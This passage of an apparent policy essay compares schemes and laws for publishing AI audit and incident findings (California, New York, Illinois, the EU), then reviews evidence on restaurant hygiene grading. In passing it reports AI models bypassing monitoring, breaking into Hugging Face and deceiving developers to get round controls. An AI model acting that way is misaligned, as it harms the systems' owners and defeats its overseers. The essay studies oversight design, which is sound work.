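Brundage and colleagues would give different readers different amounts of detail, so the name of the setting would presumably have stayed in the full report for the board, executives and some regulators. The public summary would carry one of four "AI Assurance Levels", showing how far the auditor had to take the company's word. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At level 2, they need more access and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out serious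 deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

The public might read that auditors working at level 1 had reservations about how Anthropic monitors its agents. The conclusion would come with the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would expire when they changed. Eventually an oversight body could run a public tracker showing each company's lead auditor, stated policies and latest results.

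This design's weakness is that readers must trust the auditor, because only another auditor with the unredacted report could retrace the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the firms that audit US public companies. Until such a body exists, readers of the public summary must rely on the reputation of an auditor whom the company probably chose and paid.

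Charnock and colleagues grade publication by how much detail it gives. The second of their four options, a bare statement that a review occurred, would name the developer and give the review's purpose and dates. A summary would add the main findings, the evaluators' access and their recommendations. A detailed report would also set out the methods, the evidence and the questions the evaluators could not settle. Charnock and colleagues recommend quarterly detailed reports. Under that system, the public would have learned about the monitoring bypass, and how the evaluator found it, within about three months. Anthropic could have redacted the name of the setting, but it could not have removed the finding merely because it was embarrassing.

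They prefer detail partly because it is easy to leave things out of a summary. Someone writing one may feel pressure to omit a near miss because nobody was hurt, even if it exposed an important weakness. The developer would have a limited time to correct factual errors. It would then publish a response listing the recommendations it accepts and a plan for carrying them out, followed by progress updates. However, a longer report takes more work to vet, and arguments over a larger body of evidence could delay it.

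It is less clear how narrow the redaction right would be. Charnock and colleagues point to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under which a developer could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Almost any bad finding about a product is commercially sensitive in some sense, so that category needs a tighter definition. With a tighter definition, their recommendation comes close to a public default for audits.

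Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, grade by what each party needs the finding for. An independent verification organisation is a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Its findings would go out in five forms:

- The company and the body that licenses evaluators get the full report. If the company has something to fix, the relevant regulator or court gets it too.
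- Arbitrators and expert panels get the parts that bear on the dispute in front of them.
- When an evaluation covers both a developer and a business that uses its model, each gets the findings about its own system without the other's secrets.
- Standard-setters, certification bodies and policymakers get anonymous, pooled results, such as which failures keep recurring.
- The public gets a structured statement of what the evaluators examined, the overall result and its limits.

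The public statement would apply to one version of a system in one kind of use. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not get a favorable result by withholding documents. Unresolved disputes would stay visible in the assessment record.

Under this scheme, readers might learn that Anthropic's monitoring had fallen short without learning how. Engineers at rival companies might hear of that type of flaw only after someone had combined it with others in a summary, which seems too slow. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins because OpenAI had publicly described a particular incident, and a later digest of recurring failures would have been a poor substitute. The scheme works better for customers. A hospital or bank that uses a frontier model would get findings about its own system, and neither of the other two designs makes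 much provision for such customers.

### What the laws publish

No legislature has adopted any of these schemes, but California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a cruder one. The first, California's SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. He complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar, the Daily Herald reported.

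The three acts share much of their wording. They cover developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and they put the heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that trains an equally capable model with less computing power falls outside all three. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

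The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American figure. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet the act's duties.

The table draws on the text of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the EU act and its code.

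| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
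| Other confidential reports | Summaries of risk assessments for models used in-house, normally every three months | Same | Same | Safety framework and a report on each model |
| Outside examination | None required | None required | Yearly audit of compliance | Independent evaluators, under the code |
| What companies publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus an audit summary and the redacted audit report within 30 days | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
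| What the public learns about incidents | Anonymised yearly report from January 1, 2027 | Anonymised yearly report from January 1, 2028 | Anonymised yearly report by January 1, 2029 | No duty to publish |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Same | Same | Protecting safeguards and sensitive commercial information |
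| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

The company itself writes both the safety framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks, and the report with each new model, which summarises its risk assessments. Both are useful, but neither is an outsider's finding. Under the California and New York acts, a developer must disclose how far outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but it does not have to publish what they wrote.

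The incident rules would not cover most near misses, because all three states define a "critical safety incident" mostly by its consequences. These are death or injury after someone tampers with a model or the developer loses control of it, or harm from a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The one category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In the Hugging Face break-in nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The break-in would therefore count only if OpenAI's models had used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, which could be disputed.

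Even when an incident qualifies, the notice is brief. In Illinois, the developer must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. None of the three acts requires anyone to investigate the causes and publish the result, so incident reviews like METR's at OpenAI remain voluntary. New York could change this without passing a new law, because its act lets the new office consider further publication duties, including for information that emerges after an incident.

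### Why Illinois splits audits from incidents

Of the three states, only Illinois requires a frontier developer to publish an outside auditor's report, though New York City's law on hiring software and the EU's rules for large online platforms already require companies to publish audit results. The Illinois auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied with the act, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The company must post the report, with redactions, on its website within 30 days of receiving it.

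The act requires a developer to write and follow a safety framework, and the audit tests compliance with that framework. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass while a more ambitious rival failed, so readers who compare two Illinois audits will need to read the frameworks as well.

The act instead exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law and requires the agency to produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about them. The first yearly report is not due until January 1, 2029, so an incident that a developer reports in January 2027 may not appear, even in that form, for two years. The acts direct these yearly reports to the governor and legislators and don't require the agencies to publish them, though they will presumably become public.

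There is a reasonable argument for Illinois's choice to publish audit reports but not incident reports. Audits happen every year, so publishing the reports cannot reduce the number of audits. Incidents are unscheduled, and the state learns of one mainly when a company notices it and decides that it must be reported. Fear of publicity could affect both steps. Reporting is compulsory, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but a penalty does little if nobody outside the company knows that anything happened. However, the policy withholds information about incidents that the public cannot otherwise detect, while people already know that the audits exist and would be suspicious if a report were withheld.

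Pooling findings works poorly when there are so few developers. If the agency reviews two incidents in a year, readers may be able to identify the company from any description detailed enough to learn from, and removing the identifying details may leave nothing useful.

The secrecy rules are looser than those for banks, because none of the state acts forbids a developer from publishing an account of its own incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The exemptions cover only the government's copies.

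### Who checks the redactions?

In all three states, the developer makes the redactions itself. It must describe the character and justification of each one, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the original for five years. In Illinois, the company must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. No agency has the job of comparing the redacted version with the original.

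Illinois officials would have difficulty seeing an unredacted audit report. The developer sends the state a redacted copy, and the same redactions apply if the agency or the Attorney General asks for access. Yet the act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public disclosure, so its drafters must have expected officials to obtain one in some way. The first version of New York's RAISE Act let the Attorney General see a developer's full safety protocol on request, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, but the final version drops that clause.

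Illinois still has two indirect checks. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a court could presumably order the company to produce the original. But someone would first have to suspect an improper redaction after seeing only the redacted text, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue.

The auditor is a more promising check. Illinois gives auditors access to the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act, and their audits cover the rules on redaction. An auditor in 2029 could therefore report that the company had redacted too much of the 2028 report, although the company would also decide what to redact from the auditor's 2029 report.

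The EU does better on this point because signatories to its code give the AI Office their model reports without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. An official can then compare the public summary with the original, though the public has to rely on that official to do it. The three design papers go further than the state laws, because each design lets someone outside the company check what the public version leaves out.

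### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal bills on frontier AI as of December 4, 2026. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have advanced models evaluated and block dangerous ones. These powers alone would not make any findings public.

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. Its July version would have required large developers to provide transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The sponsors' summary also includes model cards and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers write their own model cards and transparency reports, so what the public would learn from the audits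 depends on separate publication terms. The sponsors have since revised the bill.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The public would probably learn of a refusal, if only because an expected product failed to appear, but might not learn the reasons. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as resident examiners work inside large banks. Those examiners' findings stay secret, so the Act's effect on publication depends heavily on the final text's rules for evaluators' reports.

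None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so Illinois's posted audits should survive. However, Illinois lets a developer comply by meeting a federal law that the state has designated as substantially equivalent, including in its audit requirements. If officials designated a federal law that required equally strict audits but less publication, the reports could stop appearing even with the Illinois act still in force.

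The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that it gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors, a year before the Illinois duty begins. Companies may therefore have outside audits well before any US law requires them to publish one.

### The temptation to redact too much

Critics of grading object that companies will use it to hide information, for example by labeling too much as trade secrets. They also argue that an official who must choose between two categories will tend to choose the more restrictive one, because people blame officials more readily for leaks than for excessive caution.

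The worry seems reasonable given the size of the Illinois penalties. Suppose a hypothetical developer has revenue of $500 million, the lowest that counts as large, and a bad audit finding would cost it 1% of a year's sales, or $5 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, so the company would save $4 million by making an improper redaction even if the Attorney General were certain to catch it. If the chance of being caught were one in ten, the expected penalty would be $100,000. The largest developers have many times more revenue, so the fine would be even smaller relative to their losses from a bad finding. Reputation and conscience will restrain some companies, but the fine is too small to deter the rest.

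Defenders of grading can reply that the alternatives create the same temptation. Nearly everyone who wants publication by default accepts redactions for security, so they also have to decide who makes them. Under confidentiality by default, the company doesn't need to redact anything because the public sees nothing. Readers of a redacted report can at least see that something was withheld, which they can't do if the report is never published. If readers assumed the worst about each redaction, companies would also have a reason to redact less.

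The last part of the reply is weaker than it sounds, because readers can assume the worst only if honest companies have few reasons to redact, and a careful AI company has many. But the reply is right that the remedy is to change who controls the redactions. An evaluator could label each material redaction, a regulator could compare a sample of published reports with the originals, and security redactions could expire once the company had fixed the flaw. These measures would be easy to add to the existing laws, and the states' failure to include them is hard to defend.

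Reviewing redactions would not help with documents that are never released. When a statute exempts every incident report, nobody has to decide whether a particular report is dangerous, so harmless ones stay secret too. The choice to publish or exempt a whole category has to rest on evidence about what usually happens when such documents become public.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between the three positions would disappear if everyone agreed on the answers to a handful of factual questions.

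One question is whether publication makes anything safer. The safety argument for a public default depends on the named firm, or others watching it, fixing real hazards in response. Better inspection scores are weak evidence of that, because a firm can learn to please the inspector. Fewer illnesses or injuries would be stronger evidence. If publication doesn't improve safety, the case for it has to rest on people's right to know, the need to watch the inspectors and what other firms can learn.

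Publishing findings could make inspectors more lenient, which could cancel its effect on firms. Isaac predicted that examiners would give banks more lenient ratings if the public could see them. That prediction can be tested wherever inspectors' scores are public, as can the claim that companies fight harder over the wording of a public report. Graded publication could help if inspectors write frankly for the regulator and more briefly for the public, but it could also give companies two texts to bargain over.

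The earlier break-even example depended on how many reports would be lost if reports became public. That number probably differs between voluntary and compulsory reports, and between a worker who reports a colleague's mistake and a company that reports its own. Illinois has in effect assumed that the loss would be large for incident reports. This may be right, but the act provides no way to test it because it gives every incident report the same protection.

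The disagreement about security is over how well redaction and delay work, and graded publication depends on this more than the other two positions do. How long the danger lasts also matters. A short delay protects companies almost as well as permanent secrecy if they usually fix a flaw within weeks, but no fixed delay is obviously long enough when a flaw is built into how a model works and nobody knows how to remove it.

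It is unclear how much of the evidence from older industries applies to AI, where there are few firms and the person at risk may not be a customer. Effects are also hard to measure within AI because statistical methods reveal little about a handful of companies that all change their systems every few months. For now, measured effects have to come from other industries, and AI can provide only individual cases for comparison.

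## Does publishing food safety results reduce illness?

Posting restaurant grades might change the scores that inspectors give, the cleanliness of kitchens, and the number of people who get sick. Scores are the easiest to study because inspectors record them. Cleanliness is harder to study because inspectors are usually the only outsiders who see it. Illness matters most, but researchers can rarely trace it to a particular kitchen. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, laboratory tests linked only 21 of 3,280 consumer complaints to a restaurant between 2011 and 2016, according to *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020).

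### Grade cards in Los Angeles

For years the best evidence that posting grades prevents illness came from Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county's supervisors voted to have restaurants display grade cards, and inspectors began issuing them on January 16, 1998. Restaurants that scored 90 to 100 got an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Those that scored below 70 got a card showing their score.

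*The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, by the economists Jin and Leslie (2003), combines records of every restaurant inspection in the county from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of individual restaurants (from confidential sales tax data), and hospital admissions throughout California from 1995 to 1999.

The average inspection score rose from about 75 to about 90 over the period, but the cards account for only part of this increase. In July 1997 the county had dropped a subjective component that let inspectors deduct up to 40 points for their overall impression, and Jin and Leslie estimate that this change added about 8 points. The county adjusted the scoring again in March 1998, two months after the cards appeared. After allowing for both changes, they estimate that compulsory display raised scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%. This estimate relies mainly on comparing scores before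 and after the cards appeared, because every restaurant inspected after mid-January 1998 got a card, leaving no ungraded inspections from the same months to compare.

The evidence that the cards affected customer demand is stronger. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card could serve as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. When restaurants had to display their cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A added nearly $15,000 in annual revenue.

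The county's 88 incorporated cities could each decide whether to make display compulsory. Until a city did, its restaurants received a card but did not have to display it. Scores in those cities still rose by 3.25 points, almost as much as where display was compulsory. This is roughly what we would expect from the unraveling argument, because a standard card gives a clean restaurant an easy way to prove its score. But Jin and Leslie warn against reading much into the result, since owners may have expected display to become compulsory soon, as it did in most cities within a year.

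In the voluntary cities, restaurants with a B or a C did not do measurably worse on revenue than restaurants with an A, which suggests that unraveling was incomplete. Jin and Leslie attribute this to news coverage that had stressed compulsory display, which led diners who saw no card to assume that the inspector had not come yet. Dye described the same problem among investors.

### The 20% fall in hospital admissions

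In 1998, hospital admissions for food-related digestive illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders, which cleaner kitchens should not affect, rose by 2.9% in Los Angeles. Jin and Leslie used both the rest of the state and the other disorders as comparisons in their full model, and estimated that compulsory grade cards reduced food-related admissions by 20%.

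Restaurants would have had to improve a lot to produce a 20% drop in all food-related admissions. If they caused half of those admissions, for example, the admissions they caused would have had to fall by 40%. Supermarkets got cards too, which makes the 20% figure somewhat easier to believe. The whole county also had only 309 to 431 food-related admissions a year.

Even a real fall in illness would not prove that any kitchen had become cleaner, because customers might have switched to cleaner restaurants, which economists call sorting. Suppose clean restaurants make 1 diner in 10,000 sick and dirty ones 3 in 10,000, and each kind serves half of all meals. The average risk is then 2 in 10,000. If grade cards persuade a quarter of the dirty restaurants' customers to switch, the average falls to 1.75 in 10,000, a drop of 12.5%, even though no restaurant has become cleaner. For public health,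 this is as good as cleaning, but it doesn't show whether publicity improves the firm it names.

Jin and Leslie tried to separate the effect of customers switching to cleaner restaurants from the effect of kitchens improving, by tracking how much revenue moved between cleaner and dirtier restaurants in each part of the county. They concluded that switching could not explain the whole fall in hospital admissions, so the kitchens must have improved. They also found that restaurants lost fewer points for structural faults such as poor ventilation, dirty walls and broken lavatories, a drop equivalent to 19% fewer such violations. An inspector can't easily overlook a missing ventilation hood that the next inspector will notice, so this is decent evidence that owners fixed something, though it is less clear whether they fixed the things that make people sick.

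### The outbreak before the grade cards

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grading after the 20% figure was published. Officials or commentators cited the illness finding in support of grading in 61% of the adoption debates the paper identified.

Ho and his colleagues had assumed that the finding was right. They were using it to plan a randomised trial in Seattle when they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied too much for a trial to detect even a 20% effect reliably. To find out why the effect had been so visible in Los Angeles, they extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and collected the reports of confirmed illness that California requires from doctors and laboratories. These reports capture far more cases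 than hospital records do. From 1995 to 1999, Los Angeles averaged 1,701 laboratory-confirmed cases of salmonella a year, but only 213 hospital admissions.

The longer records showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before Jin and Leslie's data began. Health officials in five counties reported that illnesses linked to contaminated eggs had risen by 700% to 1,782% over six years. Much of the contamination seems to have come from one large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and cases fell for the rest of the decade. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so it had no comparable fall. In a comparison between Los Angeles and the rest of the state, the drop in illness as the outbreak ended was therefore likely to look like an effect of the grade cards.

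Neighboring Orange County had the same outbreak but did not grade its restaurants. The table shows Ho and colleagues' figures for reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces cards) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

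In the year Los Angeles introduced its cards, the rate there fell by about 20%. In Orange County it fell by about 41%.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which applies a study's method to a place where the policy did not change. If the method still finds an effect, something other than the policy must be producing it. They pretended that the rest of Southern California had introduced grade cards on Los Angeles's schedule and fitted Jin and Leslie's model to the data. The model found that the imaginary cards had cut food-related admissions by about a quarter, statistically the same as its estimate for the real ones. (San Diego and Riverside had graded restaurants for decades, but no county in the placebo group changed its policy in these years.)

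### An error in the model

There was a second problem, in the statistics. Jin and Leslie's comparison resembles what researchers call a triple difference, which subtracts one difference-in-differences from another. Let *F* be the change in food-related admissions after January 1998 and *D* the change in admissions for other digestive disorders, in Los Angeles (*LA*) and in a comparison area (*C*). The estimated effect of the cards is

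(*F*<sub>LA</sub> − *F*<sub>C</sub>) − (*D*<sub>LA</sub> − *D*<sub>C</sub>).

The first bracket removes the effect of anything that changed food poisoning in both places. The second removes the effect of anything specific to Los Angeles that changed digestive admissions in general, such as a new hospital.

With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, Ho and colleagues found that food-related admissions changed by −0.19 in both places, measured in logarithms, which is a fall of about 17%. Other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 in the comparison area. The effect is therefore

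(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01,

or practically nothing.

The original model left out a term. It let food-related and other admissions follow different paths in Los Angeles but forced them onto a single path in the comparison area. In effect, it replaced both −0.19 and 0.09 with their average, −0.05. The same sum then becomes

(−0.19 + 0.05) − (0.08 + 0.05) = −0.27,

which looks like a 24% fall in food poisoning caused by grade cards.

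The omission also made the model's results look more certain than they were. When there is no effect, a test at the usual 5% threshold should mistakenly detect one about 5% of the time. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, the model did this 22% of the time over the shortest period they studied and up to 51% of the time over a longer one.

Restoring the missing term alone weakens the original finding but does not overturn it. When Ho and colleagues made this correction and kept the original five years of data and the rest of California as the comparison, the estimated effect of compulsory display fell from about 27% to about 18% and remained statistically significant. The choice of comparison area matters more. A sizeable benefit is still plausible if Northern California shows what would have happened in Los Angeles without grade cards, and the outbreak is the main reason to doubt that it does.

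### The reply and the rejoinder

In a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that food-related hospital admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They reported that the fall was pronounced compared with central and Northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that this might be because the Los Angeles rules also affected neighbouring counties. For example, a restaurant chain might have raised its standards across the region, or people from Orange County might have eaten in cleaner Los Angeles restaurants.

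*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, a rejoinder by Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), noted that the two sides now agreed on a good deal. Jin and Leslie had accepted that results that included the missing term were "more trustworthy", and that media attention, political pressure and educational efforts made the effect of the cards hard to isolate.

They had several objections to the spillover theory:

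- Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and San Diego is about 120 miles from Los Angeles, so few people were crossing county lines for dinner.
- Spillovers should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles. Its inspectors had over 20,000 restaurants to visit once or twice a year, so the cards took months to reach the windows. Yet admissions fell throughout the region at the same time and by about the same amount.
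- The fall had begun in 1994, more than three years before the first card.
- Cleaner kitchens should have reduced other kinds of food poisoning as well, but among the illnesses doctors had to report, only salmonella fell disproportionately.

They also pointed out that spillovers would undermine the original study, which compared Los Angeles with its neighbours on the assumption that the cards did not affect those neighbours.

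The two sides also disagreed about which illnesses to count. The original list left out campylobacter, a bacterium comparable to salmonella as a cause of food poisoning. With campylobacter included and the missing term restored, the effect is no longer statistically significant, even against the rest of California. Jin and Leslie objected that campylobacter rarely causes outbreaks in restaurants. Handan-Nader and Ho responded by citing a study that attributed nearly half of confirmed cases to poultry and other meat eaten in restaurants. They added that Jin and Leslie had included campylobacter in a later article with public health researchers, and that the disease lists in the two articles matched only 31% of the time.

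The outbreak seems a much better explanation, and it also accounts for an odd detail in the original study. When Jin and Leslie separated sorting from cleaning, they found that meals at home had become safer by about as much as restaurant meals, and they credited supermarkets, which had also received grade cards. But safer eggs would also have made both kinds of meal safer. That part of their analysis used data only from Los Angeles County, so they had no ungraded county in which to check for a regional decline.

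These results don't prove that the cards had no effect on illness. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison and the model corrected, the estimated effect of compulsory display is zero, but the margin of error runs from roughly an 18% fall to a 22% rise. That range easily includes a benefit half the size of the famous estimate.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, which still stand, although some of the rise in scores came from inspectors rounding restaurants up to an A. So Los Angeles offers good evidence that diners respond to published grades, some evidence that owners do, and very little evidence that fewer people got sick.

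### New York's falling salmonella rate

*Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) uses confirmed salmonella cases to test whether illness fell after New York City introduced restaurant letter grades in 2010. It compares the city with the rest of New York State from 1994 to 2015. Between 2010 and 2015, the rate fell from 15.9 to 10.7 cases per 100,000 people in the city and from 12.9 to 11.7 in the rest of the state.

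The study used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a policy and looks for a sudden jump or a change of slope afterwards. There was no jump, but the slope changed after grading began, with the city's rate falling by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. If this continued for five years, the city's rate would be about 24% lower than it would otherwise have been.

A gradual decline makes sense if grading works by prompting owners to train staff and replace equipment. New York also has a long record of earlier cases, which is an advantage over the first Los Angeles study's five years of data. The city had switched to a points system in 2005 without publishing grades, and salmonella did not fall faster as a result. Firestone and Hedberg take this as a sign that publication, rather than scoring, made the difference.

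But the study's comparison with nearby counties raises the same difficulty as in Los Angeles. After 2010, salmonella fell by 8.8% a year in the city and by 7.5% a year in the surrounding metropolitan counties, which had not adopted the city's grades. The difference is only 1.3 percentage points a year. Either something else was reducing salmonella around New York or the city's cleaner restaurants were protecting people who lived outside the city.

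Spillovers are more plausible here than in Southern California. Manhattan's population nearly doubles during the working day, and around 550,000 of its commuters come from outside the city. Health departments count each case in the place where the patient lives, so a commuter who avoids food poisoning in Manhattan lowers the count in New Jersey or on Long Island. But commuting could explain most of the fall in suburban cases only if suburban residents did much of their risky eating in the city, and the study has no data on where people ate.

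When New York introduced letter grades, it also changed how often it inspected restaurants, increased the risk of fines, and offered more training and better online guidance. Firestone and Hedberg acknowledge that they could not tell which of these changes mattered most. They call the result an association, but recommend that other cities consider letter grades.

Scores in New York improved as well. An earlier study they cite found that 35% more restaurants earned an A in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. After 18 months, 81% of adults had seen the grades, and 88% of those people said they considered them when choosing where to eat. People tend to overstate in surveys how carefully they choose, so the revenue data from Los Angeles are better evidence of what diners do.

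Publishing grades also affects the city's own revenue. Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues, in *What a Difference a Grade Makes*, argue that regulating through consumers changes how much revenue governments collect and where it comes from, and that governments should take this into account. In New York, where restaurants that earn an A have penalties waived, better grades reduce the city's income from fines, which gives it a small financial incentive not to improve them.

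### The randomised trial in Seattle

The trial that had led Ho and his colleagues to question the Los Angeles result went ahead in 2017. King County wanted ratings in every restaurant by the end of the year, so the researchers could not leave any region without them. They instead used a stepped-wedge design, which randomised the order in which regions got ratings. One more region started each quarter, and the regions still waiting served as the comparison.

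The researchers used an algorithm to group neighbouring postal areas into four regions whose past illness rates moved together, because ordinary districts' histories of food poisoning differed too much for a good comparison. They then randomly chose one of 120 combinations of map and starting order. The design had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in reported illness and a false positive rate of 4%.

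Unlike the California and New York studies, the trial measured hygiene separately from scores. The county hired outside inspectors, trained partly by the US Food and Drug Administration, to watch how restaurant workers handled food. These inspectors issued no grades and gave the owners no reports, so neither they nor the owners would gain from a lenient assessment. They recorded 3% more violations in regions with grading than in regions without it, and 5% fewer in restaurants that had already had a graded inspection. Neither difference was statistically significant.

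Meanwhile, the county's regular inspectors recorded fewer of the serious violations that counted towards a rating and about as many of the minor ones that did not. Anyone who looked only at the official figures would have concluded that grading had made restaurants safer.

Reported foodborne illness was 14% higher under grading than expected without it, but the margin of error ranged from a 7% decrease to an increase of about 40%. Hospital admissions barely changed. Handan-Nader and colleagues also compared the whole county with a weighted average of other Washington counties that had followed the same trend since 2000, and again found no effect on admissions.

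The ratings may also have helped the county detect outbreaks. The county recorded more confirmed or probable outbreaks after grading began, and the increase was statistically significant. The new placards carried a code that led diners to instructions for reporting food poisoning, so the public may have helped investigators find more outbreaks. However, there were few outbreaks overall, most of the increase came from the first region, and an unrelated run of shellfish infections may have caused it.

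The King County trial is the best-designed of the studies, and it is strong evidence against a large, immediate benefit but weaker evidence against a small or slow one. By the last quarter of 2017 every region had ratings, so there were no unrated regions left for comparison. If grading had reduced illness by 5% a year, as it seemed to in New York, the trial would probably not have detected it.

King County also used a gentler system than Los Angeles or New York. Its placards rated restaurants as "excellent", "good", "okay" or "needs to improve", based mostly on the last four inspections and adjusted for how strict each inspector was. This is fairer than a letter grade based on one visit, but it may also worry owners less, since one bad inspection lowers the rating less and "okay" sounds better than a C.

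Even on the most favourable reading, the benefit was modest. Handan-Nader and colleagues estimated that grading would have saved roughly $220,000 a year if it had prevented 7% of cases of the county's two most common foodborne illnesses. The county's food programme had a budget of $11 million, and by one estimate it devoted 5% to 20% of its effort to the new ratings during two years of preparation. Running the ratings would cost less than preparing them, so they could eventually pay for themselves, but only if the optimistic 7% figure is correct.

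### Why a better score need not mean less illness

Part of the gap between scores and illness exists because scores can rise without restaurants getting cleaner. In Los Angeles in 1997, a change in the scoring rules raised scores more than the grade cards did.

Owners can also raise their scores with changes that prevent little illness. In Los Angeles, inspectors deducted 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for evidence of cockroaches and 2 for a dirty but working toilet. An owner with 87 points could reach an A by getting rid of the cockroaches without repairing a faulty refrigerator. The public sees only the letter, so an owner who could reach an A with either repair will often choose the cheaper one. Staff can also follow the rules more carefully during an inspection and return to their usual practices the next day.

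Illness figures are also imperfect. Most people with food poisoning never see a doctor, let alone provide a laboratory sample. If posted ratings encourage more of them to report it, recorded illness can rise while actual illness falls. New York improved its disease surveillance in 2006 and 2009, which may have partly hidden any benefit in the years that followed. One bad outbreak can also obscure a policy's effect. In King County, hospital admissions for food poisoning rose by 60% between 2013 and 2015, when outbreaks included one at the restaurant chain Chipotle.

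The most important reason may be that food is often contaminated before it reaches the restaurant. The ranch at the centre of the Southern California outbreak produced about 4.5 million eggs in six months. Careful cooking would have killed the bacteria, but a clean restaurant with an A grade could still serve those eggs raw in mayonnaise. The remedies that seem to have worked were testing, vaccination and pasteurisation at the source.

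Publicity may have helped there as well. Five counties jointly warned the public about raw eggs, which the *Los Angeles Times* called "unprecedented joint action", but nobody has separated the effect of that warning from the effect of the producers' reforms. Unlike a grade card, which names a firm and relies on the loss of customers to make the owner act, the warning named a hazard and told people how to avoid it.

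A grade for the egg ranch could have reduced illness only by influencing the restaurants and supermarkets that bought its eggs, because diners seldom know which farm supplied them. Business buyers might well respond to grades, and could be more demanding than diners, but we can't infer this from the restaurant studies. With AI, the people harmed can be even further removed from the buying decision, because a victim such as Hugging Face need not be the developer's customer.

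## Does publishing workplace violations reduce injuries?

Harm is easier to trace to its source at workplaces than at restaurants. A fall from a roof happens at a known address, and US employers must report the worst accidents to the government. Researchers have used these records to study both government press releases about factories and building sites and the safety figures that mining companies give their investors.

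### Press releases above a penalty cutoff

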